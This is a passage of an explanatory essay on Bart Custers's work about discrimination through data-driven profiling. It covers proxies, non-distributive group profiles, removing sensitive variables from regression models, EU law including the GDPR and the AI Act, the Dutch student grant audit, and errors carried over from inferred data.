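# Bart Custers on discrimination by profiling and data mining

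## Profiling, proxies and Custers's early work

Profiling means ascribing characteristics to people, usually to decide something about them, such as whether to give them a loan, what to charge them, or whether to check their tax return. Companies and governments now build many profiles by computer from large datasets. These profiles can put women or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage even when nobody intends it and the data don't include sex or ethnicity. Bart Custers, a Dutch legal scholar with a background in law and physics, has written about this problem since the early 2000s. His Leiden University staff page, *Bart Custers*, lists him as professor of Law and Data Science and head of eLaw, the university's centre for law and digital technologies.

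His work on the subject runs from a 2003 conference paper to a 2023 comparison of European constitutions. In his doctoral dissertation on medical data, *The Power of Knowledge*, Custers (2004) warned that organisations increasingly judge people as members of groups, such as those who share a postcode or eat peanut butter. *Data Dilemmas in the Information Society* (Custers, 2013) introduced a volume he co-edited, much of which came from a project on building legal and ethical rules into data mining software. In May 2026, a subcommittee of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called for an end to the Dutch government's current uses of data-driven profiling, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026).

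### From data to group profiles

Data mining is the automated search for patterns in large datasets. In the encyclopedia entry *Data Mining and Profiling in Big Data*, Custers (2018) describes it as the third of five steps: collecting data, preparing them, mining them, interpreting the results and deciding how to act on them. An analyst can start from a hypothesis and check it against the data. Data mining can also work from the bottom up, where the software finds a pattern nobody was looking for and any theory comes afterwards. The usual techniques are clustering (forming groups with similar properties), classification (sorting people into predefined classes) and regression (fitting a mathematical function to the data).

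A group profile is a set of characteristics ascribed to a group, and so to its members, whether or not each member has them. Custers gives everyday examples. Smokers live, on average, a few years less than other people. Residents of some postcode may have an unusually high chance of asthma. Drivers of red cars might get lung cancer more often than drivers of blue ones, and an insurer could use that fact without assuming that a car's colour causes cancer, because a profile needs only a correlation.

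If 12% of residents in the asthma postcode had asthma, compared with 8% nationally (both figures are invented), the area would have a raised rate, but 88% of its residents would not have asthma. An insurer that charged the whole postcode extra would be charging those residents for an illness they don't have. Custers calls such a profile "non-distributive" because it holds for the group, and for people considered as members of it, but not for each of them as an individual. A distributive profile holds for every member separately.

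Anton Vedder, an ethicist then at Tilburg University, makes a finer distinction in his part of *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report by FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity. If every member of a group has a 30% chance of dying before the age of 30, the profile is distributive, because that chance applies to each of them. If 30% is only the average, some members may run a far smaller risk, and a healthy applicant may still be refused life insurance because of their postcode. Vedder also points out that traditional privacy rules do not apply to an average, because nobody can trace it back to a particular person, so any objection has to rest on fairness and equal treatment. The people affected will find it hard to object, because often only the profiler knows that the group exists. In *KDD*, a 1999 article named after "knowledge discovery in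 databases", Vedder had used the term "deindividualization" for the broader tendency to judge people by the characteristics of a group instead of their own.

### When a profile is unreliable, and when it is not

Errors can enter a profile while it is being built. Custers writes that the certainty of a pattern depends on the integrity of the data and the size of the sample. The FIDIS report adds that incorrect or incomplete records produce false positives (people the profile wrongly picks out) and false negatives (people it misses). These errors can also spread, since one organisation may use another's profile as data.

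A profile can also lead to errors in use, even when the data are good. Custers addressed this problem in a short 2003 conference paper. He argued that group profiles usually contain statistics, so an organisation that applies them will judge some people by characteristics they do not have, and that this can strongly affect the benefits and drawbacks of profiling. A person misjudged in this way might be denied a job, a loan or a fair insurance premium.

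Custers thought better statistics were only a partial solution, because even a perfectly reliable group profile may result in unjustifiable treatment. He looked for a broader one in new ethical, legal and technological standards that recognise the harm particular types of information can do. His claim about perfect reliability seems right. If reliability means that the profile describes the group correctly, an insurer could measure the asthma rate to three decimal places without making the 88 healthy residents any better off. A profile that divides the postcode by age or medical history would help some of them, though it might also single out a smaller group for worse treatment.

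Judging people by averages is not always wrong, and insurance could hardly exist without it. Custers accepts that profiles help organisations select target groups, tailor services and save money, but he also identifies seven possible harms. The first is unjustified discrimination, for instance when decision-makers use profiles that contain ethnicity or gender. The second is stigmatisation, which can follow when a profile becomes public knowledge. Dehumanisation means regarding people as datasets, and de-individualisation means regarding them as parts of a group. People lose privacy when a profiler predicts something they did not want to disclose. Such a prediction is inferred data, meaning data about a person that is derived from other data and that the person did not supply and nobody directly observed. People may also lose autonomy, since profiling is often opaque to them. Finally, they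 may learn things they would rather not know, such as their life expectancy.

He adds that many of these effects can be good or bad, depending on who uses the profile and how. An insurer might charge residents of the asthma postcode higher premiums, or the city might open a new clinic there.

### What European law forbids

Discrimination has the most developed body of law of any item on that list. The law forbids basing certain decisions on characteristics such as religion or sex, which are called discrimination grounds and differ from country to country. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of such a ground. Custers (2023), in *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, gives the example of an employer who refuses an applicant because of ethnic background. Indirect discrimination is using an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a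 disadvantage without sufficient justification. His example is a restaurant that bars dogs and so excludes blind guests who come with a guide dog. Most jurisdictions prohibit both forms, even when unintended.

Under the European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The criterion is appropriate if it serves the aim, and necessary, roughly, if no less harmful criterion would serve it. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove its case. Direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin has no such general defence, only narrow exceptions. In his 2023 paper, Custers explains indirect discrimination as the use of neutral grounds with the same effect as direct discrimination.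 His explanation leaves out the justification test, which matters when he classifies real cases.

Data protection law has a separate list, the special categories of personal data, or "sensitive data", which include ethnic origin and health. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. The list only partly overlaps with the discrimination grounds. Sex, for example, is a discrimination ground everywhere in the EU but is not sensitive data under Article 9. Custers often uses "sensitive" more loosely, to cover both ethnicity and gender.

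### Three routes to discrimination

Custers writes that if a company uses an algorithm to find the ideal profile for a top manager, the algorithm may conclude from the available data that the ideal candidate is a middle-aged white man. If most managers in the dataset fit that description, the result is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the company treats a pattern in who got the job in the past as evidence of who would do it well. People of other backgrounds were missing from the data and so never had a fair chance. Custers warns that more accurate data may not help. Every record in the personnel files could be correct, and the files would still contain no evidence about the people the company never hired.

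Bias by proxy is harder to spot than the open bias in the manager profile. A proxy is a neutral characteristic, such as a postcode, that correlates with a protected one and can stand in for it. Custers's standard case is redlining, in which an organisation ascribes characteristics to people based on their postcode, which may strongly indicate their ethnic background. The name comes from American lenders' practice of marking on a map the districts they would not serve. Some attributes in a modern dataset will correlate with the forbidden ones, even though, as Custers notes, having so many attributes makes the forbidden ones seem easy to avoid. Removing sensitive data from a model may therefore not prevent discrimination.

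Neutral criteria can also hide intentional discrimination. An employer who does not want to hire women can tell a rejected applicant that another candidate "better matched the team", and she will have great difficulty proving otherwise. Custers calls this masking and classes it as intentional indirect discrimination. European case law suggests that it is direct discrimination. In its 2015 *CHEZ* judgment, about an electricity company that hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure introduced for reasons of ethnic origin is direct discrimination, even if it affects every resident of the district alike. On that reading, the employer would lose the justification defence altogether. The discrimination would still be hard to prove, and Custers notes that the weak point is often enforcement rather than the law.

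He also considers intentional discrimination unlikely when decisions rest on data, since software has no intentions. But the people who choose the variables do, and Vedder had already pointed out that a profiler can hide the use of a sensitive profile by connecting it to trivial properties.

### The Princeton Review's prices

Custers illustrates proxies with the real case of the Princeton Review, an American company that sells tutoring for the SAT, a university admissions test. Its website asked customers for their ZIP code, the American postcode, before quoting a price. Harvard students noticed that the price changed with the code. Larson, Mattu and Angwin then investigated for the newsroom ProPublica in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*. They collected the prices for every ZIP code in July and August 2015 and compared them with census data for 26,892 areas. The most expensive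 package cost between $6,600 and $8,400, depending on the area.

Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices, so Custers's "almost twice as likely" is accurate. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review* reports that Asians made up 4.9% of the American population and more than 8% of the population in the higher-priced areas. This is consistent with the ratio of 1.8, which would imply a share of about 8.5% in those areas. The figures describe residents, however, and the reporters did not know who had bought a course.

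People in high-income areas were about twice as likely to face a higher price, but Asians were more likely to face one even in poorer areas. When Larson and colleagues looked only at areas below the national median income, the ratio for Asians rose to 2.2. In areas above the median it was 1.4. Leaving out New York City, where everyone got the top price, did not significantly change the results. Wealth does little to explain the price in one ZIP code in Flushing, in the New York borough of Queens, where 70.5% of the population was Asian, the median household income was $41,884, and residents were quoted $8,400.

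The company replied that its prices depended on local tutor costs and competition, and that any group concentrated in places like New York, including journalists, would pay more. This may well describe the mechanism correctly, but it is weaker as a defence because ethnic origin is a discrimination ground and being a journalist normally is not.

ProPublica reported that such price differences were not illegal in the United States, where the rule against unintentional racial discrimination covered housing and employment. Custers calls the case indirect discrimination without qualification, which is premature under the European test. The study establishes the disadvantage, but a court would also need to know whether the price regions tracked the cost of tutors, and neither Custers nor the reporters give any figures on that.

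### A lender and a district

In an invented example, a city has 10,000 households, of which 2,000 belong to an ethnic minority, and every household applies for a loan. A lender finds that 8% of borrowers in one district default, and decides to refuse everyone who lives there. The district has 1,000 households, of which 700 belong to the minority.

| | Minority households | Other households | All |
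|---|---|---|---|
| In the city | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Share refused | 35% | 3.75% | 10% |

A minority household is more than nine times as likely as any other to be refused, even though the rule doesn't use ethnicity. The profile is also non-distributive in Custers's sense, because at a default rate of 8%, 80 of the 1,000 refused households would have failed to repay and the other 920 would have repaid. This can happen even if the data are accurate and the 8% is exactly right. It is the kind of case Custers had in mind in 2003, in which a reliable profile may still lead to unjustified treatment.

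The lender's aim of avoiding losses is legitimate. To show that the rule is appropriate, the lender would need evidence that 8% is clearly above the default rate in the rest of the city. Necessity is harder to show. If checking each household's income and repayment records would identify most of the 80 without shutting out the 920, the lender will struggle to explain why it had to refuse the whole district. The table would also be the same if the lender had drawn the boundary on purpose to keep the minority out.

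## Why deleting ethnicity from the data does not stop discrimination

The lender in the last example had no data on ethnicity, and its rule still shut out more than a third of the minority. Organisations that do hold such data often delete it before building a model, to avoid discrimination. Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, and Custers argued in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination* (2016) that deleting the data can make discrimination harder to avoid.

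The paper starts from two aims of regulation, preventing data-driven decisions from discriminating and keeping the collection and storage of personal data to a minimum. Žliobaitė and Custers call these aims contradictory from a computing perspective, because a modeller needs the sensitive data to remove its influence. This overstates the legal conflict a little. The GDPR's minimisation rule lets an organisation hold the data it needs for a legitimate purpose, and preventing discrimination is surely one. Article 9's ban on processing ethnic data is the harder obstacle.

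Žliobaitė and Custers support their claim with regression models and a short proof. Their salary data come from a Princeton University collection and appear to be a dataset from a 1985 textbook by Weisberg. According to its documentation, *Professor Salaries*, that dataset was compiled for a court case about women's pay and covers all 52 permanent and tenure-track staff of a small Midwestern college. If this is the right dataset, the protected characteristic was sex, which Article 9 does not cover, so Article 9 would not stop a European college from repeating the exercise. The example illustrates the mechanism, but data on 52 people at one college are not enough to show how common it is.

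### What a missing variable does to a model

The proof assumes that salaries really follow this rule:

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e

Here y is a person's salary and x is a legitimate variable, such as years of education. The sensitive variable s is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. The base salary is b₀, and b₁ is the extra pay for each year of education. β is how much more a minority member earns on average than someone else with the same education, so it is negative if employers underpay the minority. The last term, e, is random noise that averages zero.

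Suppose a data scientist deletes s and fits a straight line to salary and education alone. The usual method, ordinary least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope is Cov(x,y)/Var(x), where the variance Var(x) measures how widely education varies and the covariance Cov(x,y) measures how far education and salary rise and fall together. Žliobaitė and Custers then replace y with the true rule. The base salary drops out because a constant does not vary with anything, and the noise drops out on average. What remains is:

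estimated slope = b₁ + β · Cov(x,s)/Var(x)

The second term is omitted variable bias, the error in a model's coefficients when it leaves out a relevant variable that correlates with the included ones. It disappears only if β is zero, meaning ethnicity never affected pay, or if education and ethnicity are uncorrelated. When the minority has less education on average, Cov(x,s) is negative. If β is also negative, their product is positive and the model overestimates the slope, attributing part of the ethnic penalty to a lack of schooling.

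This is a standard result, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper's contribution is to apply it to discrimination. The appendix's formula for the estimated base salary mistakenly leaves out the average effect of s. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives the correct formula and adds that the bias in the slope would remain even with infinitely many observations.

### Four workers

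An invented example shows the size of the effect. Salaries, in thousands of euros, equal 20 + 2x − 4s, so each year of education beyond some minimum (x) adds €2,000 and belonging to the minority (s = 1) subtracts €4,000. Each group has two workers.

| | Education (x) | Actual salary | Model without s | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority worker | 4 | 28 | 26 | 26 |
| Majority worker | 6 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
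| Minority worker | 2 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Minority worker | 4 | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| Gap between group averages | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The majority earns 8 more on average. Two more years of education account for 4 of this, and the penalty accounts for the other 4. Without s, the best line is 14 + 3x, so the slope rises from 2 to 3 and the predicted gap falls to 6. Fitting the full rule and then replacing −4s with −2 for everybody gives the corrected model, 18 + 2x. Its predicted gap is 4, the part due to education.

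Deleting ethnicity has therefore removed half of the discriminatory gap. With one legitimate variable, the share that remains equals the squared correlation between education and ethnicity, which is one half here. Deletion would remove all of the discriminatory gap if education and ethnicity were unrelated, and none of it if education predicted ethnicity perfectly.

### Does deletion amplify discrimination?

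Writing alone in 2017, Žliobaitė went further than the joint paper's abstract and said that deletion "is likely to amplify discrimination". Her example doesn't support this for the average gap. In it, ten people earn 1000 plus 100 per year of education, minus 500 if they are immigrants. Without ethnicity, the fitted model becomes 602 plus 128 per year of education. The average gap between natives and immigrants is 760 in her data, about 333 under the model without ethnicity and 260 under the corrected model, so only about 73 of the original 500 penalty remains in the average gap after deletion.

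The remark is right about the reward for education, which rises from 100 to 128 in her example and from 2 to 3 among the four workers. This matters most to people with the least education. The minority worker with two years of education gets 20 both under the openly discriminatory rule and after deletion. A minority worker with one year would drop from 18 to 17, so deletion does amplify the discrimination against that person. Deletion also harms people outside the minority, since a majority worker with two years of education would drop from 24 to 20.

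Deletion becomes less effective as a dataset gains variables. In a linear model with several neutral variables, the surviving share is the proportion of the variation in s that they jointly explain, and adding a variable can raise this proportion but not lower it. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports a test on the Adult data, a set of American census records used to predict who has a high income. Removing gender barely changed the models' accuracy or their disparate impact, a measure that compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction. One likely reason is that the records also list people as husbands or wives.

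Deleting every variable correlated with ethnicity is not a practical solution either. According to *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), this may leave a predictor "virtually useless", and finding all the correlations in a large dataset may be impossible. For the four workers, it would mean deleting education too and paying everyone 26.

### Using ethnicity in training but not in decisions

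Žliobaitė and Custers propose keeping the sensitive variable while building the model and removing it afterwards. The modeller first fits salary to education and ethnicity together, so that each gets its own coefficient, and then replaces the ethnic term with the same constant for everyone. An employer who uses the finished model never has to ask applicants about their ethnicity.

The constant depends on which salaries were wrong. Žliobaitė explains that it should be zero if the majority's pay was correct, and β if the minority's pay was correct. She suggests β times the minority's share of the data, which gives −2 in the example. The choice changes the total wage bill but not the gap.

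The proposal belongs to a field called discrimination-aware data mining, after the title of a 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini. Custers worked with people from this field early on, and co-wrote *Big Data Mining, Fairness and Privacy* (2011) with Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues. Kamiran and Calders define the field's central task in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). The modeller has to take training data that contain unlawful discrimination and build a classifier that is as accurate as possible without repeating that discrimination in its predictions. Some methods alter the training data, others add a penalty for unfairness during training, and others adjust the results afterwards.

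Amir Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, point out that most of these methods use the sensitive attribute somewhere, even when the finished model doesn't take it as an input. This supports the 2016 paper's main point. They also extended the question from regression to classification and found that removing the attribute can make a classifier less fair, depending on the dataset and the algorithm.

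In their hiring example, the qualified women have better grades and the qualified men have more experience. A single linear model learns mainly from the men, who are the majority, and is right for 97% of them but only 64% of the women. Separate models for men and women classify everyone correctly. But to use them, an employer would have to check each applicant's sex when deciding, which Žliobaitė and Custers want to avoid. In Europe, applying a different hiring rule to each sex would also expose the employer to a claim of direct discrimination.

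### What the remedy takes for granted

The regression remedy assumes that the ethnic penalty is the same amount for everyone. If employers instead paid the minority less for each extra year of education, no single constant could correct it. Omitted variables can also distort the remedy itself. If the minority has less work experience and the data don't record experience, β will include part of the effect of experience, and the modeller will remove a legitimate difference along with the discrimination.

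The remaining gap of 4 may not be fair either. In *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) argued that other attributes may explain part of a difference between groups, and that earlier techniques were wrong to try to remove all of it. But an attribute that explains a difference does not necessarily justify it. If schools held the minority back, a model that rewards schooling carries that disadvantage into pay. The Weisberg data raise a similar problem because they include each professor's rank. The college decided who got promoted, so treating rank as neutral could hide the discrimination at issue in the court case. A regression cannot determine which variables are legitimate. Under the law on indirect discrimination, an employer that rewards education would have to show that the job requires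 it.

The remedy can't help people who are missing from the data either, such as the candidates a company never hired as managers.

When the sensitive attribute is missing, some organisations estimate it, for instance from names and addresses. Suppose an analyst guesses the ethnicity of the four workers and mixes up the two with four years of education. The regression then gives a bonus of 4 for the minority instead of a penalty, and a slope of 4. Replacing the bonus with a constant leaves a gap of 8, which is as large as the original and worse than after deletion. Two errors in four guesses is an extreme rate, but wrong guesses could also widen the gap in practice, because errors in guesses based on addresses may well be linked to education. An estimate of someone's ethnicity also counts as sensitive data, so Article 9 still applies.

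### Controlling access or controlling use

Custers had already moved away from deletion as a safeguard before the regression study. In *Responsibly Innovating Data Mining and Profiling Tools*, Custers and Schermer (2014) reported on a project to build data mining tools that protect privacy and take account of discrimination. They concluded that limits set in advance, such as access controls, anonymity and a fixed purpose for each dataset, increasingly fail when databases are linked and analysis is automated. They proposed relying more on responsibility and transparency afterwards, and focusing on how people may use data instead of who may see it.

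Their subtitle distinguishes "discrimination sensitive" from "privacy sensitive" attributes. Someone's sex is rarely a secret, but decisions based on it can discriminate. A search history is private but is not a ground of discrimination. Hiding data may protect the search history, but it does little to prevent sex discrimination if other variables reveal a person's sex. The 2016 paper adds a statistical reason for the same shift, since nobody can hold an organisation responsible for a disparity that nobody can measure.

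Controls on use work only as well as they are enforced, however, and collecting ethnic data creates risks from the start. In a presentation, the Dutch legal scholar Van Bekkum (2023) listed several: collection may itself infringe privacy and have a chilling effect, the data may leak, and someone may later use them for another purpose. He considered no safeguard perfect. Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) become less useful as they become more private, and entrusting the records to a third party is complex. VU Amsterdam's *Fairness versus Privacy* calls sensitive data essential for research on fair AI, but says accurate data remain hard to get. Collecting data only from volunteers is less intrusive, though the people with the most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

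### The GDPR and the AI Act

Van Bekkum and his colleague Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether the GDPR needs a new exception for this purpose. They summarise the problem in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An organisation that wants to check its AI system for ethnic discrimination may not know its applicants' ethnicity, and the two researchers argued that Article 9 prevents it from using such data in many circumstances. An exception would let organisations test their systems but would also bring the risks van Bekkum listed.

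Future of Privacy Forum's *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity* takes nearly the opposite view. It describes the idea that the GDPR stops employers from monitoring diversity as a "seemingly persistent myth", and argues that some employers need diversity data to comply with equality law. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Article 9 has an exception for obligations under employment law, which can help an employer but not a lender checking its loan applicants.

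Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act would have allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, deleted Article 10(5) on 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to apply, and replaced it with a broader Article 4a.

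The conditions in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and applies strong security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
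- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Article 4a extends the permission to deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, but the article does not oblige them to look for bias. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" for all providers and deployers.

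As of December 2026, organisations may already rely on Article 4a, but the AI Act's duty to examine high-risk systems for bias does not yet apply. That duty starts in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A separate proposal on the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

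The new article gives Žliobaitė and Custers much of what they asked for, since a modeller could rely on it to fit a regression with ethnicity and then remove the ethnic term. But a company that retrains its model every year may have to collect the data again each time, because it must delete them after each correction. The ban on access by other parties also seems to stop the company from giving the records to an outside auditor.

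### The Dutch student grant checks

A Dutch case shows that a small amount of personal data may be enough to detect possible discrimination. DUO, the agency that pays student grants in the Netherlands, gave more money to students who lived away from their parents, and used a risk profile to choose whom to check for fraud. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) report in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* that the profile gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. The profile did not include ethnicity, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say that these three criteria can act as proxies for it. They suggest testing whether the criteria, alone or in combination, predict a student's ethnicity.

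Such a test can reveal a proxy, but to find out whether the agency checked one group more often, an investigator has to compare selection rates by origin. DUO had no record of its students' origins, so Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, obtained figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The figures showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others. The Dutch government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination.

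The case supports Custers's broader claim that neutral criteria can disadvantage a minority. It doesn't test the omitted variable argument, because DUO's staff drew up the profile from experience rather than by fitting a model to past decisions. A fixed points scheme like this may also fall outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, in which case Article 4a would not apply.

The audit also narrows the claim that preventing discrimination requires sensitive personal data. Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for groups of students, so Algorithm Audit could measure the disparity without seeing any individual's origin. Under Article 4a, an organisation that can get such totals would struggle to show that it needs individual records to detect bias. Correcting a model as Žliobaitė and Custers propose is harder with such totals, because the regression has to separate the effect of ethnicity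 from that of education, and the number of people selected in each group is not enough to do that.

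## How errors in one profile enter the next

The salary model in the previous section used facts that an employer could look up, such as years of education. Many profilers also use data that someone else's profiling produced. *Profiling as Inferred data* (Custers, 2018), a short "provocation" written for a book on ten years of profiling research, treats a profile as new data that a company can store, sell and use in another analysis. People usually describe profiling as turning raw data into knowledge.

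Inferred data may be exact, as when a company works out someone's age from a date of birth, or estimated, as when it guesses someone's intelligence from their Facebook likes. Once both kinds are in a database, a later user may not be able to tell them apart.

### Filling gaps

Custers sees some advantages in reuse. An organisation can fill in missing values with inferred ones, or use them to check the values it has. If a customer's file gives an income of €400,000 and everything else about her suggests €40,000, somebody probably typed an extra zero. He expects datasets enriched this way to be more complete and more accurate.

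The check works only if the inferred value comes from somewhere else. A credit score calculated from the €400,000 would seem to confirm it.

A gap may also be deliberate. In an earlier article, *Predicting Data that People Refuse to Disclose*, Custers (2012) pointed out that people may tell their doctor things they would not tell their car insurer. Predicting the missing answer undermines what he calls informational self-determination, a person's right to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. He was also less hopeful about accuracy in that article, because a prediction may be worse than the answer the person would have given. Someone who wants a fair decision may therefore disclose the information after all, which Custers calls a privacy paradox.

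This pressure could reinforce itself. Suppose an insurer gives better terms to people with higher incomes and assumes that everyone who leaves the question blank earns €30,000. Anyone who earns more has a reason to answer. Once they do, the people who still leave it blank earn less on average, so the insurer lowers its estimate, which gives more of them a reason to answer. Leaving the question blank also gives limited protection. Mühlhoff (2022) explains in *Predictive Privacy* that these predictions compare one person's behaviour with the data of many others, which may be anonymous.

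### Counting income twice

Custers's main example is an insurer that buys a dataset from a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. The dataset contains people's incomes, along with credit scores the broker has inferred. If the broker used income to calculate the scores, income affects the premium twice, once directly and once through the credit score.

He gives no figures, so the following ones are invented. Every item is on a scale from 0 to 100:

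credit score = 0.6 × income + 0.4 × payment history

premium score = 0.5 × income + 0.5 × credit score

If the broker records a customer's income as 10 points too low, the direct effect is to lower her premium score by 5 points. The error also lowers her credit score by 6 points, and half of that carries over to the premium score, which makes the total error 8 points. Income therefore counts for 80% of the premium score, although the insurer thinks it counts for half.

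This is double counting, and on its own it does not make errors grow from one round to the next. It may not even be a mistake. If the insurer chose the weights by hand, it probably gave income more influence than it intended. But if it fitted them to past claims, with both variables in the model, the regression will have accounted for the overlap, and the claims may support the 80%. The error for the customer with the wrong income is 8 points in either case.

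Double counting also makes the error harder to remove. If she persuades the insurer to correct her income, 5 points disappear, but the other 3 stay in the credit score. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects personal data to inform the organisations it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It does not require the company to inform its supplier, so she would do better to start with the broker.

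### When the error comes back

Custers moves directly from the insurance example to self-fulfilling prophecies and "positive feedback loops", where "positive" means self-reinforcing. The example is missing a step, because in a loop the output has to return as input. That could happen if the higher premium left the customer short of money and she missed payments, which then lowered her next credit score.

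Suppose that half of each year's total error returns in this way the next year, while the original error of 10 stays in the data. The error is then 10 in the first year, 15 in the second, 17.5 in the third and 18.75 in the fourth, and it approaches 20. If a share r returns each year, the limit is 10/(1 − r). With r at 0.9 the limit would be 100, and if the whole error returned every year, it would grow by 10 a year without limit. Custers does not estimate r. His paper contains no measurements, so it describes how errors could grow but does not establish how often they do or by how much.

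The loop also keeps an error going after someone corrects its source. If the broker fixed the income record when the total had almost reached 20, about 10 points would remain the next year and 5 the year after. By then every entry in the database is true, including the missed payments.

Custers gives a better example of a loop in his work on policing. In *Profiling and Predictions*, a chapter on cybercrime research, Custers (2021) describes police who concentrate on neighbourhoods with ethnic minorities. Their databases fill up with people from those minorities, who then appear more prone to crime in an analysis of the databases. He adds that in most countries the police may collect data only on suspects and convicted criminals, so researchers have no comparable data on anybody else. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and the data protection scholar Helena Vrabec (2024) note that the police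 are likely to use such profiles to decide where to patrol next, which completes the loop.

Even this loop does not necessarily make the bias worse, because the effect depends on how the police use the records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and the police start with 60 of their 100 officers in one district. About 60% of the recorded offences will come from that district. If the police then allocate officers in proportion to the records, the split stays at 60 to 40 and the original bias remains. But if they move five more officers each year to the district with more recorded crime, the other district will have none left after eight years.

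Some profiles become less effective as people use them. Custers imagines border police discovering that drug traffickers wear white tennis socks under their suits. Once the police have arrested those traffickers, the profile no longer helps them find anyone. He recommends updating profiles continuously and giving them expiry dates. This would remove outdated profiles, but it wouldn't correct errors caused by where the police patrol, because the new data would come from the same streets as the old. To correct those, the police would need figures that don't depend on where they patrol, such as surveys of victims.

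### What the GDPR lets a person check

People may struggle to find and correct these errors themselves. The GDPR gives them several rights over their personal data, but Custers observes that it does not use the term "inferred data" and that most of the rights seem to concern the data used as input. A group profile, like Vedder's averages, may not be personal data until a company applies it to someone. In an example from Custers and Vrabec, a company does this by recording that John, a teenager, has a 55% chance of being a gamer.

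Custers and Vrabec went through the rights one by one. They found that all of them cover data that a company obtained from the person or from a third party. Their results for data that the company generated itself are much more mixed:

| Right in the GDPR | Inferred data | Categories and profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous | Partially |
| Access (Article 15) | Partially | Partially |
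| Rectification (Article 16) | No | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | No |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Only in connection with an objection | Only in connection with an objection |
| Portability (Article 20) | Likely no | No |
| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Yes |

The rights to information and access include "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Custers wrote in 2018 that few people thought this covered the algorithm itself, the weight of each item or other people's data. Without those, he argued, nobody can check whether a company has inferred something correctly. If a credit agency gives a woman a 30% risk of default, for example, that figure depends on how many similar people defaulted. To check it, she would need their records and the agency's definition of "similar". Her own repayment record would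 not settle the question, because the estimate could have been right even if she repaid in full.

His claim is too broad for inferences about facts that she knows, such as her religion or her taste in music. It seems right for predictions, and this weakens the right to rectification in particular. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) write in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that the person who wants a correction has to prove with objectively verifiable evidence what the accurate data are. That is easy for a date of birth but hard for a prediction, or for an emotion that software has read from someone's face. She also has to know about the inference, which the company may treat as a trade secret.

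The company may reply that its inference is statistically correct, even if it is wrong about her. This is the old problem of the non-distributive profile, used here as a legal defence. The EU's Court of Justice judges accuracy by the purpose of the data, a test it repeated in a 2025 case from Hungary. Häuselmann and Custers would therefore demand much more accuracy for a loan than for a film recommendation. The table's plain "no" goes further than Custers and Vrabec's discussion, which leaves open whether the person or the company would win such a dispute. Article 16 also lets people add a statement to incomplete data, but the company does not have to use it in later analyses.

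Erasure is more promising in theory, but a company may infer the same information again. Custers and Vrabec describe a municipality that deletes a record by hand and gets it back overnight from a central government database.

Data portability lets people take their data to another company, but only data they have "provided", which includes observed behaviour but not inferences. Custers mentions a loophole in which a company draws its inferences and then deletes the original data, leaving the customer little to take. Excluding inferences can also help customers, because a wrong score does not move with them, although the new company may still buy it from a broker.

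The right to object is absolute only for direct marketing. Elsewhere it applies when a company relies on a legitimate interest or the public interest, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. Custers also thinks objecting to profiling altogether may be too drastic for someone who only wants a mistake corrected.

### Two judgments on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In a chain of profiles, it matters which company makes the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

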